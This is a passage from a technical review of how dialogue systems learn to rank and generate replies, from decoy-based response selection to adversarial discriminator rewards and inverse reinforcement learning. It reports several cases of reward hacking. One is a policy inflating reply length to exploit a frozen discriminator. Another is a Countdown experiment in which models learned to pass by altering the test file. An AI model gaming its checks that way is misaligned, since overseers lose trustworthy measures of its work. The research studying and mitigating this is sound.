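In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested the weakness by asking annotators to write irrelevant replies that borrowed words from the context. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and one of the decoys is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" The resulting dataset, DailyDialog++, has five such decoys and five acceptable replies for each of 11,429 contexts.

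They built their own scorer by training BERT, a general-purpose language model, on Reddit conversations with random decoys. The table shows its accuracy at separating acceptable replies from each kind of decoy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Random decoys | Human-written decoys |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Plus Reddit, random decoys | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Plus DailyDialog++, random decoys | 88.3% | 66.8% |
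| Plus DailyDialog++, both kinds | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The Reddit stage used hundreds of millions of exchanges but improved accuracy on the human-written decoys by less than two points. Adding 500 hard decoy replies across 100 contexts helped far more, raising the share of human-written decoys that the scorer rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%.

Sai and colleagues also scrambled acceptable replies to test whether their scorer relied on more than vocabulary. It accepted 88% of the original replies, 69% with their words jumbled and 60% with their words in reverse order. A policy trained against such a scorer could score well by listing relevant words.

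Writing decoys by hand is slow, so Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, generated them. They catalogued seven kinds of error that on-topic replies contain, such as a wrong tense or a line that belongs to the other speaker. For example, after "What starting salary would you expect here?", the reply "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary" is on topic, but only the employer, who asked the question, could say it. One of their methods, mask-and-fill, blanks out parts of a relevant message and has a language model fill the gaps as if the message belonged to a different conversation. Another has a model write a reply to an unrelated context using keywords from the real context.

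A BERT ranker trained with random decoys was 77.8% accurate on the human-written decoys in DailyDialog++. Training with mask-and-fill decoys raised accuracy to 87.5%, and training with human-written ones raised it to 91.2%. The scores also agreed better with human ratings of mostly machine-written replies. The rank correlation was 0.31 for random decoys, 0.37 for human-written decoys, and 0.40 for the best keyword method.

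All the rankers that Gupta and colleagues tested tended to reject good replies that answer indirectly. For example, "It is supposed to rain this week" is a good answer to "Will you join us for the concert?", but it shares almost nothing with the question.

Harder decoys also change what a perfect ranker measures. If they come from some other distribution $q(y \mid x)$, the same derivation gives

$$S^*(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x) + c(x).$$

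The choice of decoys affects only the second term. The first is still how often people send the reply. Suppose the decoys in the laptop example came equally often from each of the five replies. The second term would then be the same for all of them, so the ranker would favour the most common one, A, "Oh no, that sucks". Even with these better decoys, it would pick empty sympathy instead of an irrelevant anecdote.

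### Good replies marked wrong

A context usually has many acceptable replies, but in response selection any of them used as a decoy is marked wrong. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Logic Unveils Truth, While Disguise Obscures It*, measured how often this happens. They took 200 contexts from Douban, a Chinese social networking site, and drew five decoys for each context with each of six methods. Five annotators marked the decoys that were acceptable replies, and a decoy counted as mislabelled if most of the annotators marked it.

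With random sampling, 3.29% of decoys were mislabelled. The rate was 5.63% for mask-and-fill, which includes safeguards against mislabelling, and between 6.95% and 7.42% for four other ways of finding hard decoys. Sai and colleagues found a similar rate for random decoys in English. They avoided short, generic replies when sampling, but their annotators still confirmed only 95% of 500 decoys as irrelevant.

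At the Douban rate of a few per cent, 49 random decoys would include 1.6 acceptable replies on average. With nine decoys, about a quarter of the questions would have at least one acceptable decoy, and a ranker that chose one would be marked wrong.

With random decoys, these mislabelled replies are part of the reason for the $-\log p(y)$ term in the optimal score. A reply that suits many contexts often appears as a decoy, and training lowers its score each time. More data cannot remove this effect because it is part of the optimal score.

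Choosing the hardest decoys makes mislabelling more likely, because the decoy that looks most like a good reply may well be a good reply. In *Sampling Matters!*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2019) drew ten random replies for each context and tested several rules for choosing the decoy from them. With their strongest ranker on the Ubuntu data, choosing at random gave a Recall@1 of 77.7% among ten candidates. Always choosing the reply that the ranker currently scored highest lowered this to 73.6%, and always choosing the lowest-scoring one lowered it to 72.1%. The best rule chose a decoy that scored slightly below the real reply, but reached only 78.5%. For their simplest ranker, drawing new random decoys throughout training helped more, raising Recall@1 from 63.8% to 69.1%.

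Fu and colleagues tried to control the problem during training. Their method infers hidden features of each message, such as its topic or emotion, and a second network chooses which features the decoys should have as the ranker improves. For a BERT ranker, this raised Recall@1 from 80.8% to 81.9% on Ubuntu and from 28.0% to 32.5% on Douban. The Douban test is harder because its candidates come from a search for relevant replies. It is also more meaningful because people labelled the candidates and could accept more than one.

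### When every candidate comes from a generator

When a chatbot ranks its own drafts, the task differs from the one in training. Every draft is an attempt to answer the current message, so nearly all of them are on topic, and none is the reply a person sent.

Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, built a response-selection dataset from conversations between Amazon Alexa users and a chatbot. For each turn, they collected candidate replies from several generators, some using templates and others based on GPT-2. Annotators marked every candidate as appropriate or not. The training set contained 17,778 appropriate and 78,273 inappropriate replies from 1,501 conversations.

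The researchers then trained the same BERT ranker on different versions of this data and tested each trained ranker on annotated candidates from 142 other conversations. Since a turn could have several appropriate candidates, Recall@1 here means the share of turns whose top-ranked candidate was appropriate.

| Accepted replies in training | Decoys in training | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| All that annotators accepted | Candidates that annotators rejected | 65.9% |
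| One per context | Candidates that annotators rejected | 62.8% |
| One per context | Replies similar to the accepted one | 53.3% |
| One per context | Mask-and-fill | 53.2% |
| One per context | Random, half from the same conversation | 50.6% |
| One per context | Random, from other conversations | 48.8% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 3% and 13% from using several accepted replies and human-verified decoys. Both figures are percentage points of Recall@1. The 3-point gain is between the first two rows, which differ only in the number of accepted replies. The 13-point gain is between the first row and mask-and-fill, so it combines the effects of better decoys and more accepted replies. Better decoys alone raise Recall@1 by 9.6 points, from 53.2% to 62.8%.

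The smaller gain, 3 points, is uncertain because results for the version with one accepted reply had a standard deviation of 5 points across five random samples. The advantage of annotated decoys is much better supported, although the annotated training data had the benefit of coming from the same chatbot as the test.

The dataset's counts imply that choosing a candidate at random would succeed roughly 40% of the time, and a ranker trained in the standard way, with random decoys, did less than ten points better. A stronger ranker trained on the Ubuntu logs did no better on the Alexa candidates, at 48.6%. Fu and colleagues report that this type of ranker puts the real reply first 91.1% of the time on the Ubuntu test. The difference in subject matter explains some of the drop, but a high score on random decoys did not predict a high score on this task.

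Training on synthetic hard decoys did not close the gap either. In *MERCY*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) tested existing scorers, without further training, on machine-written candidates from conversations between people and chatbots. The best was the ranker that Gupta and colleagues had trained with keyword-guided decoys. Its top choice was acceptable 53.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice. On DailyDialog++, which resembles its training data, the figure was 98.5%. The decoys had taught it to avoid particular errors in human-written conversations, which hardly helped it choose among a chatbot's drafts.

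### The return of human labels

The most effective repairs all rely on people. Sai and colleagues had annotators write more than 57,000 decoys, and two others checked each one. For the Alexa dataset, people judged every candidate. Ghazarian and colleagues trained their own ranker on crowd workers' ratings and a large language model's comments on whether each reply was relevant. On a re-annotated sample of the chatbot conversations, the ranker's top choice was acceptable 55.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% for an earlier scorer trained on the same ratings. The task thus remained hard for rankers of this size even with human labels.

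Test sets also need people to check the decoys. For *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020), Sato, Akama and colleagues searched film subtitles for lines that shared content words with the real reply. Five crowd workers rated each line, and the team discarded any line that most of the workers found acceptable. In one question about using a camera, the real reply is "Do I have to focus it?" and every decoy also contains the word "focus". Word matching alone picked the real reply from four candidates 46.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% when the decoys were random.

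Sato and colleagues used the test to rank ten reply generators without human judges. With filtered decoys, its ranking correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking. Random decoys gave an average correlation of 0.43, but this varied from 0.06 to 0.67 across 100 random test sets, so the result depended heavily on which decoys were drawn. With only ten systems, the 0.48 was not statistically significant, and the evidence that filtering improves the ranking is weak.

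These labels remove the main advantage of response selection, that the log supplied the right answers without annotation. Annotators who judge a chatbot's own drafts produce nearly the same data that a preference model learns from. The log still supplies realistic contexts, but the annotators now decide which replies are good.

Recent research has begun to use language models to write some of the replies and decoys. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large models to evaluate dialogue, still uses DailyDialog++ but has GPT-4 write both acceptable replies and hard decoys for two other datasets. Random decoys are also still used. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) tests rankers on the Ubuntu corpus with one, two or five random decoys, and *A Multi-view Discourse Framework for Integrating Semantic and Syntactic Features*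 (2025) uses a similar set-up.

This work shows that researchers still use response selection as a benchmark. Its current commercial use is less clear. Smart Reply was deployed, but the published account dates from 2017, and the Alexa chatbot that Hedayatnia and colleagues studied used hand-written rules to choose the reply that users heard.

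## Scoring a reply by whether it passes as human

A ranker trained on decoys from other conversations is poor at choosing among a chatbot's own drafts. Adversarial imitation uses those drafts as the decoys. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(x, y)$ that a person wrote the reply $y$ in the context $x$. The chatbot then trains by reinforcement learning with $\log D(x, y)$ as its reward, so its reward is higher for replies that pass as human. Developers usually keep retraining the discriminator on the chatbot's latest replies. No one has to label the replies, because whether each came from the log or the chatbot already shows if a person wrote it.

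### The optimal discriminator

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person sends reply $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy does. With equal numbers of human and policy replies, training the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log(1 - D)] = \sum_y \big[\,p \log D + q \log(1 - D)\,\big].$$

Each reply has its own term in the sum, so the best $D$ for each can be found separately. Setting the derivative, $p/D - q/(1-D)$, to zero gives

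$$D^*(x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + q(y \mid x)}.$$

The score therefore depends only on how often people send a reply relative to how often the policy sends it. Suppose that in the laptop example a policy already gives the expert's advice, C, 80% of the time and each of the other replies 5% of the time.

| | Reply | People | Policy | Discriminator | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
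| A | Oh no, that sucks | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2 |
| B | Put it in rice | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 3 |
| C | Unplug it, don't power it on… | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 9 |
| D | no idea lol | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| E | Same here, beer… | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |

The best reply scores lowest because people seldom give it and the policy often does. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training on this reward with $\beta = 1$ multiplies each reply's probability by its discriminator score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The share of C falls from 80% to 24%, and average usefulness falls from 7.5 to 3.4.

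If the developer keeps retraining the discriminator and there is no penalty for leaving the starting policy, the best the policy can do is copy people exactly. Its average reward against a perfect discriminator satisfies

$$\sum_y q \log \frac{p}{p+q} \;\le\; \log \sum_y \frac{pq}{p+q} \;\le\; \log \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first step holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The second holds because $pq/(p+q)$ is at most $(p+q)/4$ for each reply, and these bounds add up to one half. Both sides are equal only when $q = p$. In the example, the policy that usually gives expert advice receives an average reward of −2.33. An exact copy of the people in the log receives −0.69, and its replies have an average usefulness of 2.3.

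Ordinary next-token training has the same optimum, so the two methods differ only when the policy cannot copy people exactly. Next-token training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which heavily penalises a policy for missing anything people say, so a limited model spreads its probability widely. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that adversarial training with $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ as the reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ instead. This penalises the policy for saying things people would not, so a limited model concentrates on a few replies it can imitate well. Both objectives measure only how closely the policy matches human replies, regardless of whether those replies are useful.

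The approach has roots in apprenticeship learning, a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning a task from an expert's demonstrations. The method alternates between finding a classifier that separates the expert from every strategy tried so far and finding a new strategy that the classifier classifies as the expert. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, notes that Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function but stress that it need not be the reward anyone cares about.

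Christiano's example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learning system cannot. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. A system trained against that classifier can spend its time trying to collect stars and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano suggests that the human should inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars, so that the next classifier has to rely on another difference. This is not possible with a log of past conversations, because the people in it can't change what they said.

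### Adversarial dialogue systems in 2017 and 2018

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to open-ended conversation. It borrowed adversarial training from image generation and compared the discriminator to the judge in a Turing test, who tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The policy was a reply predictor trained on film subtitles.

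A single score for a whole reply gives little information about its individual words. If someone asks for a name and the policy answers "I don't know", the discriminator gives a low score to all three words, even though "I" could also begin "I am John". The researchers therefore scored each partial reply by having the policy finish it five times and averaging the discriminator's scores for the completed replies.

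Training on this reward alone broke down after a few hours. Once the policy's replies got worse, the discriminator rejected nearly all of them, and the policy had no examples of replies that would pass. The researchers fixed this by alternating the adversarial updates with ordinary training on human replies.

Crowd workers compared the adversarial system with one that reranked replies by mutual information. They preferred the adversarial system's reply 62% of the time and the other's 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. In simulated three-turn conversations, the split was 72% to 10%. The same training did not clearly improve machine translation. The researchers suggest that it helps most where many different outputs are acceptable.

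They also trained a separate evaluator to spot machine-written replies and counted how often each system fooled it. A perfect imitator would do so 50% of the time. Their best adversarial system fooled the evaluator 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for beam search. Plain sampling from the ordinary reply predictor, with no adversarial training, reached 37.2%, even though it produced incoherent replies such as "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects".

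Sampling from a predictor roughly reproduces the frequencies of human replies, which is what fooling a discriminator requires. Beam search returns typical replies far too often. The evaluator was also too weak to catch much of the nonsense that sampling produced. Li, Monroe and colleagues added a second test, which measured how well a classifier could distinguish each system's replies from randomly chosen human replies. Accuracy was 95.2% for the adversarial system and 67.9% for plain sampling, so many of the sampled replies had little to do with the conversation.

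Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, argued that a poor discriminator gives a sparse and unstable reward, which can lead a policy to give the same reply in every context. They tried adding a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. They also tried combining this bonus with a reward model that scored each word, in place of the discriminator. The reward model used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

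They trained all the systems on 157,000 film dialogues and had people rate the replies from 0 to 2. The 2017 method averaged 0.39, no better than the 0.40 of a plain reply predictor. The variety bonus raised this to 0.53, and the word-level reward to 0.54. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the word-level reward somewhat more clearly, by 36% to 27%. They still found 59% of the best system's replies unusable.

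These results do not directly contradict those from 2017, which came from different data and a different comparison system, but they suggest that adversarial training was fragile with the small models of the time.

### Telling sources apart and ranking candidates

A discriminator can be very accurate and still be of little help in choosing the best reply. Suppose people in a log never capitalise the first word of a message and the policy always does. A discriminator that checks only the first letter separates human messages from the policy's perfectly, but gives all the policy's drafts the same score. If one draft happened to begin in lower case, it would get the highest score regardless of its advice.

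Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, provide the most detailed recent evidence on this. Their method, PARED, restricts the discriminator to eight named features of a reply:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, each rated by a language model
- the shares of five topics in the text
- length in tokens

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, so a developer can see how much weight each one gets.

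Despite the title, the experiments test whether a model can imitate another language model, GPT-5.1, rather than humans. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in response to prompts from an existing set of conversations, under instructions to address either an adult or a child. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each pair of replies in both orders. The researchers treated inconsistent verdicts as ties and left them out of the win rates.

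The researchers first trained one discriminator per audience to separate the demonstrations from replies by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured each discriminator by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen demonstration higher than a randomly chosen model reply. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On held-out examples, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

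They then used the scores to pick the best of 16 candidate replies. The highest-scoring reply won 58.2% of decided comparisons against another candidate picked at random from the same 16. It won 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult result was statistically compatible with no benefit.

Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too alike for selection to help much. Another possible cause is that much of the original discriminators' accuracy came from recognising which model had written the text, which doesn't help in best-of-16 because all the candidates come from the same model. In a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of replies, with and without the audience instructions, the AUC was only 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original discriminators' pooled predictions.

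Sun and van der Schaar had tried to avoid this problem by having their discriminator distinguish between a single model's replies before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Differences between the two sets are then more likely to reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations than who wrote the text.

### Frozen and refitted discriminators

Wiliński and colleagues also used the discriminator as a training reward for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They started from a version fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations. They compared fitting the discriminator once and freezing it with refitting it throughout training on a mixture of the original data and the policy's recent replies. The win rates below are against the original model, before any fine-tuning.

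| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length at the end | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC at the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate, all eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate, without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The frozen discriminator gave length a positive weight, and the policy exploited this. Its replies grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator rated the policy's replies as more expert-like than the demonstrations about 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.076), but the policy's win rate was lower than the 79.0% that fine-tuning alone had achieved.

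A discriminator can be unreliable on replies unlike those it was trained on. This one had learned a formula that worked for replies of ordinary length but was wrong for the very long replies the policy began to send. Refitting adds those long replies to the training data, labelled as the policy's, so extra length no longer counts as a sign that the expert wrote the reply.

The same thing happens in the laptop example. A policy trained against the frozen discriminator in the table, with no penalty for drifting, would end up always sending A. If the developer then retrained the discriminator, A's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.31, and every reply the policy had abandoned would score 1.

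The last row of the table suggests that refitting helped mainly by blocking this one shortcut. Without the length feature, the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the refitted one, though a developer will not always know which feature to remove. The frozen discriminator also did not cause runaway length when training started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues saw the same failure with a discriminator that used the full text. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers to prompts from public chatbot conversations. When they froze the discriminator, replies grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when they trained the discriminator alongside the policy.

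Retraining the classifier on only the latest replies creates a different problem, because training can then go in circles. Christiano describes the classifier and the policy as opponents in a game, and warns that the policy can switch from one trick to another, then return to the first once the classifier no longer detects it. Christiano's remedy, which Abbeel and Ng's method already includes, is to train against all the strategies that have appeared so far. PARED's refitting partly does this by giving half the weight to the original data.

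### What refitting cannot repair

Refitting the discriminator keeps the policy from drifting away from the demonstrators, but doesn't make it better than them. If the demonstrators are the people in the laptop log, a perfectly refitted discriminator trains the policy to reply as they did, with sympathy, advice about rice and "no idea lol". Once the policy matches them, every reply scores 0.5 and the reward no longer distinguishes good replies from bad ones. Christiano notes that Abbeel and Ng's method likewise never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk that its features can measure.

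This matters less when the demonstrators are good. Ye and colleagues trained student models to copy a strong model, and the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored about as well as GPT-5-Chat when another language model graded the answers. Human judges generally preferred the adversarially trained models to ones only fine-tuned on the same answers.

PARED's gains may come partly from its features as well as its demonstrations. Two of the eight features are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which are close to what a designer wants, so the researchers also trained policies directly on the average of those two ratings, with no discriminator. The table gives win rates against each original model.

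| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Direct ratings alone | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct ratings | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen clearly did better when it learned from the demonstrations how to combine the features than when it used the direct ratings, but Gemma did better with the direct ratings, with or without fine-tuning. The gains also may not have come from closer imitation. During PARED training, the fine-tuned Qwen model's replies moved further from the demonstrations on the eight features taken together, even as the judge came to prefer them.

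Recent evidence from real human conversation is scarcer. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 2,207 meetings and trained a model to continue each one from partway through, given a question the participants still had to settle. Their discriminator uses the softmax loss from response selection, with the real continuation as the right answer and the model's attempts as the wrong ones.

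In pairwise comparisons by human judges, the adversarially trained model had an average win rate of 66% for progress on the question, compared with 58% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 70% for human-likeness, compared with 55%. The real continuations did better than both models on each measure. The gain in human-likeness was about twice the gain in progress on the question, as one would expect from this reward. Huang and colleagues caution that the discriminator's score is not a policy-independent measure of quality.

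### Demonstrators with correct answers

Imitation is more promising when the demonstrators are reliably right. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that uses question-and-answer pairs to train models to reason, without a program that checks the answers. The discriminator, called a critic, is a language model that reasons before it decides.

An ordinary discriminator classifies one answer at a time. As the policy approaches the expert, the discriminator's accuracy falls toward chance and the reward becomes mostly noise. RARO's critic instead compares an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a full reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a partial reward for a tie. The critic also trains on stored answers from earlier in training,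 which guards against the forgetting that Christiano describes.

On Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the expert answers reached 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers reached 57.7%. On a broader set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO, 49.3% with the best alternative that had no checker, and 66.2% with a checker. For poetry, GPT-5 preferred the RARO model's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model's poem.

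Several parts of the design improved accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic was given only one answer at a time, to 35.9% when the critic did not reason, and to 35.4% without the stored answers.

RARO's critic could also rank candidates from a single source, which PARED's discriminator did poorly. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. This probably worked because the expert answers were correct, so the critic could often identify the expert's answer by checking which answer was right. In a conversation log, human replies may differ from the policy's in ways unrelated to correctness.

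### Adding a checkable reward

Another option is to let the discriminator judge only the manner of a reply and leave correctness to something else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this with a method called VARL. Its reward is

$$R(x, y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \cdot D(x, y),$$

so a reply that fails earns nothing, however human it looks. The method uses $D$ instead of $\log D$ because a logarithm of a probability is negative, and a reply that passed would then score below one that failed. In the laptop example, a checker that accepted only C would leave C with a reward of 0.06 and every other reply with zero. C would rank first even though it looks the least human.

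The researchers tested VARL on fixing bugs in short programs, with human corrections as the demonstrations. Training on the unit tests alone made the model more accurate, but it tended to rewrite programs from scratch. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits about as small as human ones. With the discriminator as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits but became no more accurate. Damani and colleagues conclude that style is easier to imitate than correctness because it is visible in every demonstration, while correctness is only implicit.

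The discriminator can also make a flawed check harder to exploit. In a version of Countdown where the model could pass by altering the test file, training on the test result alone taught it to cheat. Adding a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model left the cheating rate above 96% at every strength tested. With VARL the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. Another model had written the demonstrations, and about 10% of them contained cheating. Once the policy cheated more often than that, the discriminator could use cheating to recognize the policy's outputs, and it scored them lower. This protection depends on the demonstrations being mostly free of cheating.

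Short stories have no equivalent of a unit test, so the check was a language model's preference between the policy's story and a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model. Training on the preference alone did slightly better but made more than half the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

Here too, the discriminator relied heavily on length when it saw the full stories, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues replaced the stories with short descriptions of their plot, style and tone, which made training more stable. As with PARED's named features, the developer had to decide in advance which aspects of human writing the policy should imitate.

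## When copied behaviour reveals a reward

Some researchers argue that imitation can recover speakers' goals as well as their style. If people tend to say what they think is worth saying, how often they give a reply in a log is evidence of how much they value it. Inverse reinforcement learning is based on this idea, and under one assumption the idea allows a reply predictor to be used as a reward model.

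### The exponential-choice assumption

The assumption is that people choose better replies more often, but not always, according to the rule

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x, y)/\alpha)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(r(x, y')/\alpha).$$

Here $r$ is the speakers' reward and $\alpha$ measures how noisy their choices are. With a small $\alpha$ they nearly always pick the best reply, and with a very large one they pick almost at random. Taking logarithms gives

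$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so a perfect predictor ranks replies exactly as the speakers' reward does, without any labels. The size of the rewards remains unknown, because doubling both $r$ and $\alpha$ leaves every choice unchanged.

### From logits to rewards

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The paper interprets the logits as a soft Q-function, $Q(s, a)$. This is the total reward to expect from choosing token $a$ after text $s$ and choosing later tokens by the exponential rule, including a bonus for keeping those later choices varied.

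The interpretation rests on an identity. A method called inverse soft-Q learning looks for the Q-function that best explains a set of demonstrations. For text, its objective is to maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[ Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t) \Big], \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s, a)/\alpha),$$

where $s_t$ is the context plus the reply's first $t-1$ tokens. Each bracket equals $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the token that the person wrote. The objective is therefore the ordinary next-token objective, and a trained model's logits already solve it.

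The reward for a single token is its Q-value minus the value of what follows, a step known as the inverse Bellman operator:

$$r(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = \alpha \log p(y_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

Over a whole reply, each $V$ is subtracted at one token and added back at the next. Only the first survives, if the value after the last token is zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t) = \alpha \log p(y \mid x) + V(s_1).$$

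Li, Xu and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. It ranks complete replies to the same message exactly as plain likelihood does, so it also gives higher scores to short and repetitive text.

The rewards for individual tokens are less meaningful than the total, because next-token training does not determine how the total is divided among the tokens. Suppose a model gives the opening words "Oh" and "Unplug" logits of 3 and 1, and after "Unplug" gives "it" and "everything" logits of 4 and 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the reply "Unplug it" earns −3.1 for its first token and 4.0 for its second, or 0.9 in total. Adding 10 to both of the later logits changes the two rewards to −13.1 and 14.0, but leaves the total and every probability the same.

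Li, Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly an imperfect predictor can misjudge preferences. They assume that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context, the predicted preference differs from the true one by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2\alpha T \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha T \varepsilon.$$

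The factor of one quarter is the steepest slope of $\sigma$, and each reply's reward can be wrong by up to $\alpha T \varepsilon$. The guarantee is weak for replies of ordinary length. With $\alpha = 1$ and 100 tokens, keeping the error within 10 percentage points requires $\varepsilon \le 0.002$, so the model's probability for every token must be within about 0.2% of its true value. This includes tokens that people almost never write, and a log provides little evidence about those.

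### What maximising the reward returns

If speakers already follow the exponential rule, training a policy on their recovered reward cannot teach it anything new about them. Let $p$ be the distribution of human replies and $H(\pi)$ the entropy of the policy. Maximising reward plus entropy, and maximising reward alone, give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) = \alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = p,$$

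$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \alpha \log Z(x) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p(y \mid x)] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{always the likeliest reply.}$$

The first returns the original predictor. In the laptop example, the second always gives reply A, "Oh no, that sucks". This scores higher on the speakers' reward, since $\log p$ is −0.80 for A and averages −1.30 over the replies people sent, but it is slightly worse than sampling for the person asking.

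Li, Xu and colleagues accept that a second round would not help, because the policy would already be optimal for the reward. They argue that the first round still helps, citing a theorem about errors that accumulate over a reply and an experiment in mathematics.

### Compounding error

A reply predictor learns only from text that people wrote. When it writes a reply itself, it is prone to compounding error, because one odd token puts it in a context unlike those in the log, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

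Suppose every good token earns one point, and a model has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each token and earns nothing from its first slip onwards. A 100-token reply then loses 4.9 points on average and a 200-token reply loses 18.8, nearly four times as many. If the model lost only one point per slip, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 points.

The theorem bounds how far two policies fall short of the people in the log, measured by the people's true reward. The bound is of order $T^2 \varepsilon$ for the predictor and $T\varepsilon$ for a policy that maximises the endogenous reward, so the second bound grows in proportion to the length $T$. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning corrects compounding error.

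Both results are upper bounds, however, so a smaller bound for one policy does not show that it does better. The comparison also depends on leaving out entropy. The theorem assumes that people maximise reward plus entropy, and by the first equation above, the predictor $\hat p$ falls short on that objective by $\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p)$. This shortfall is at most $\alpha T \varepsilon$, which already grows only linearly, without any reinforcement learning.

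Other theory also suggests that plain imitation suffers less than its reputation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study imitation with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The proof compares whole sequences, asking how likely two policies are to differ anywhere along the way, and so avoids adding up errors step by step. If a user rates a reply once, as a whole, $R$ is fixed and length drops out. If every token can earn a point, $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

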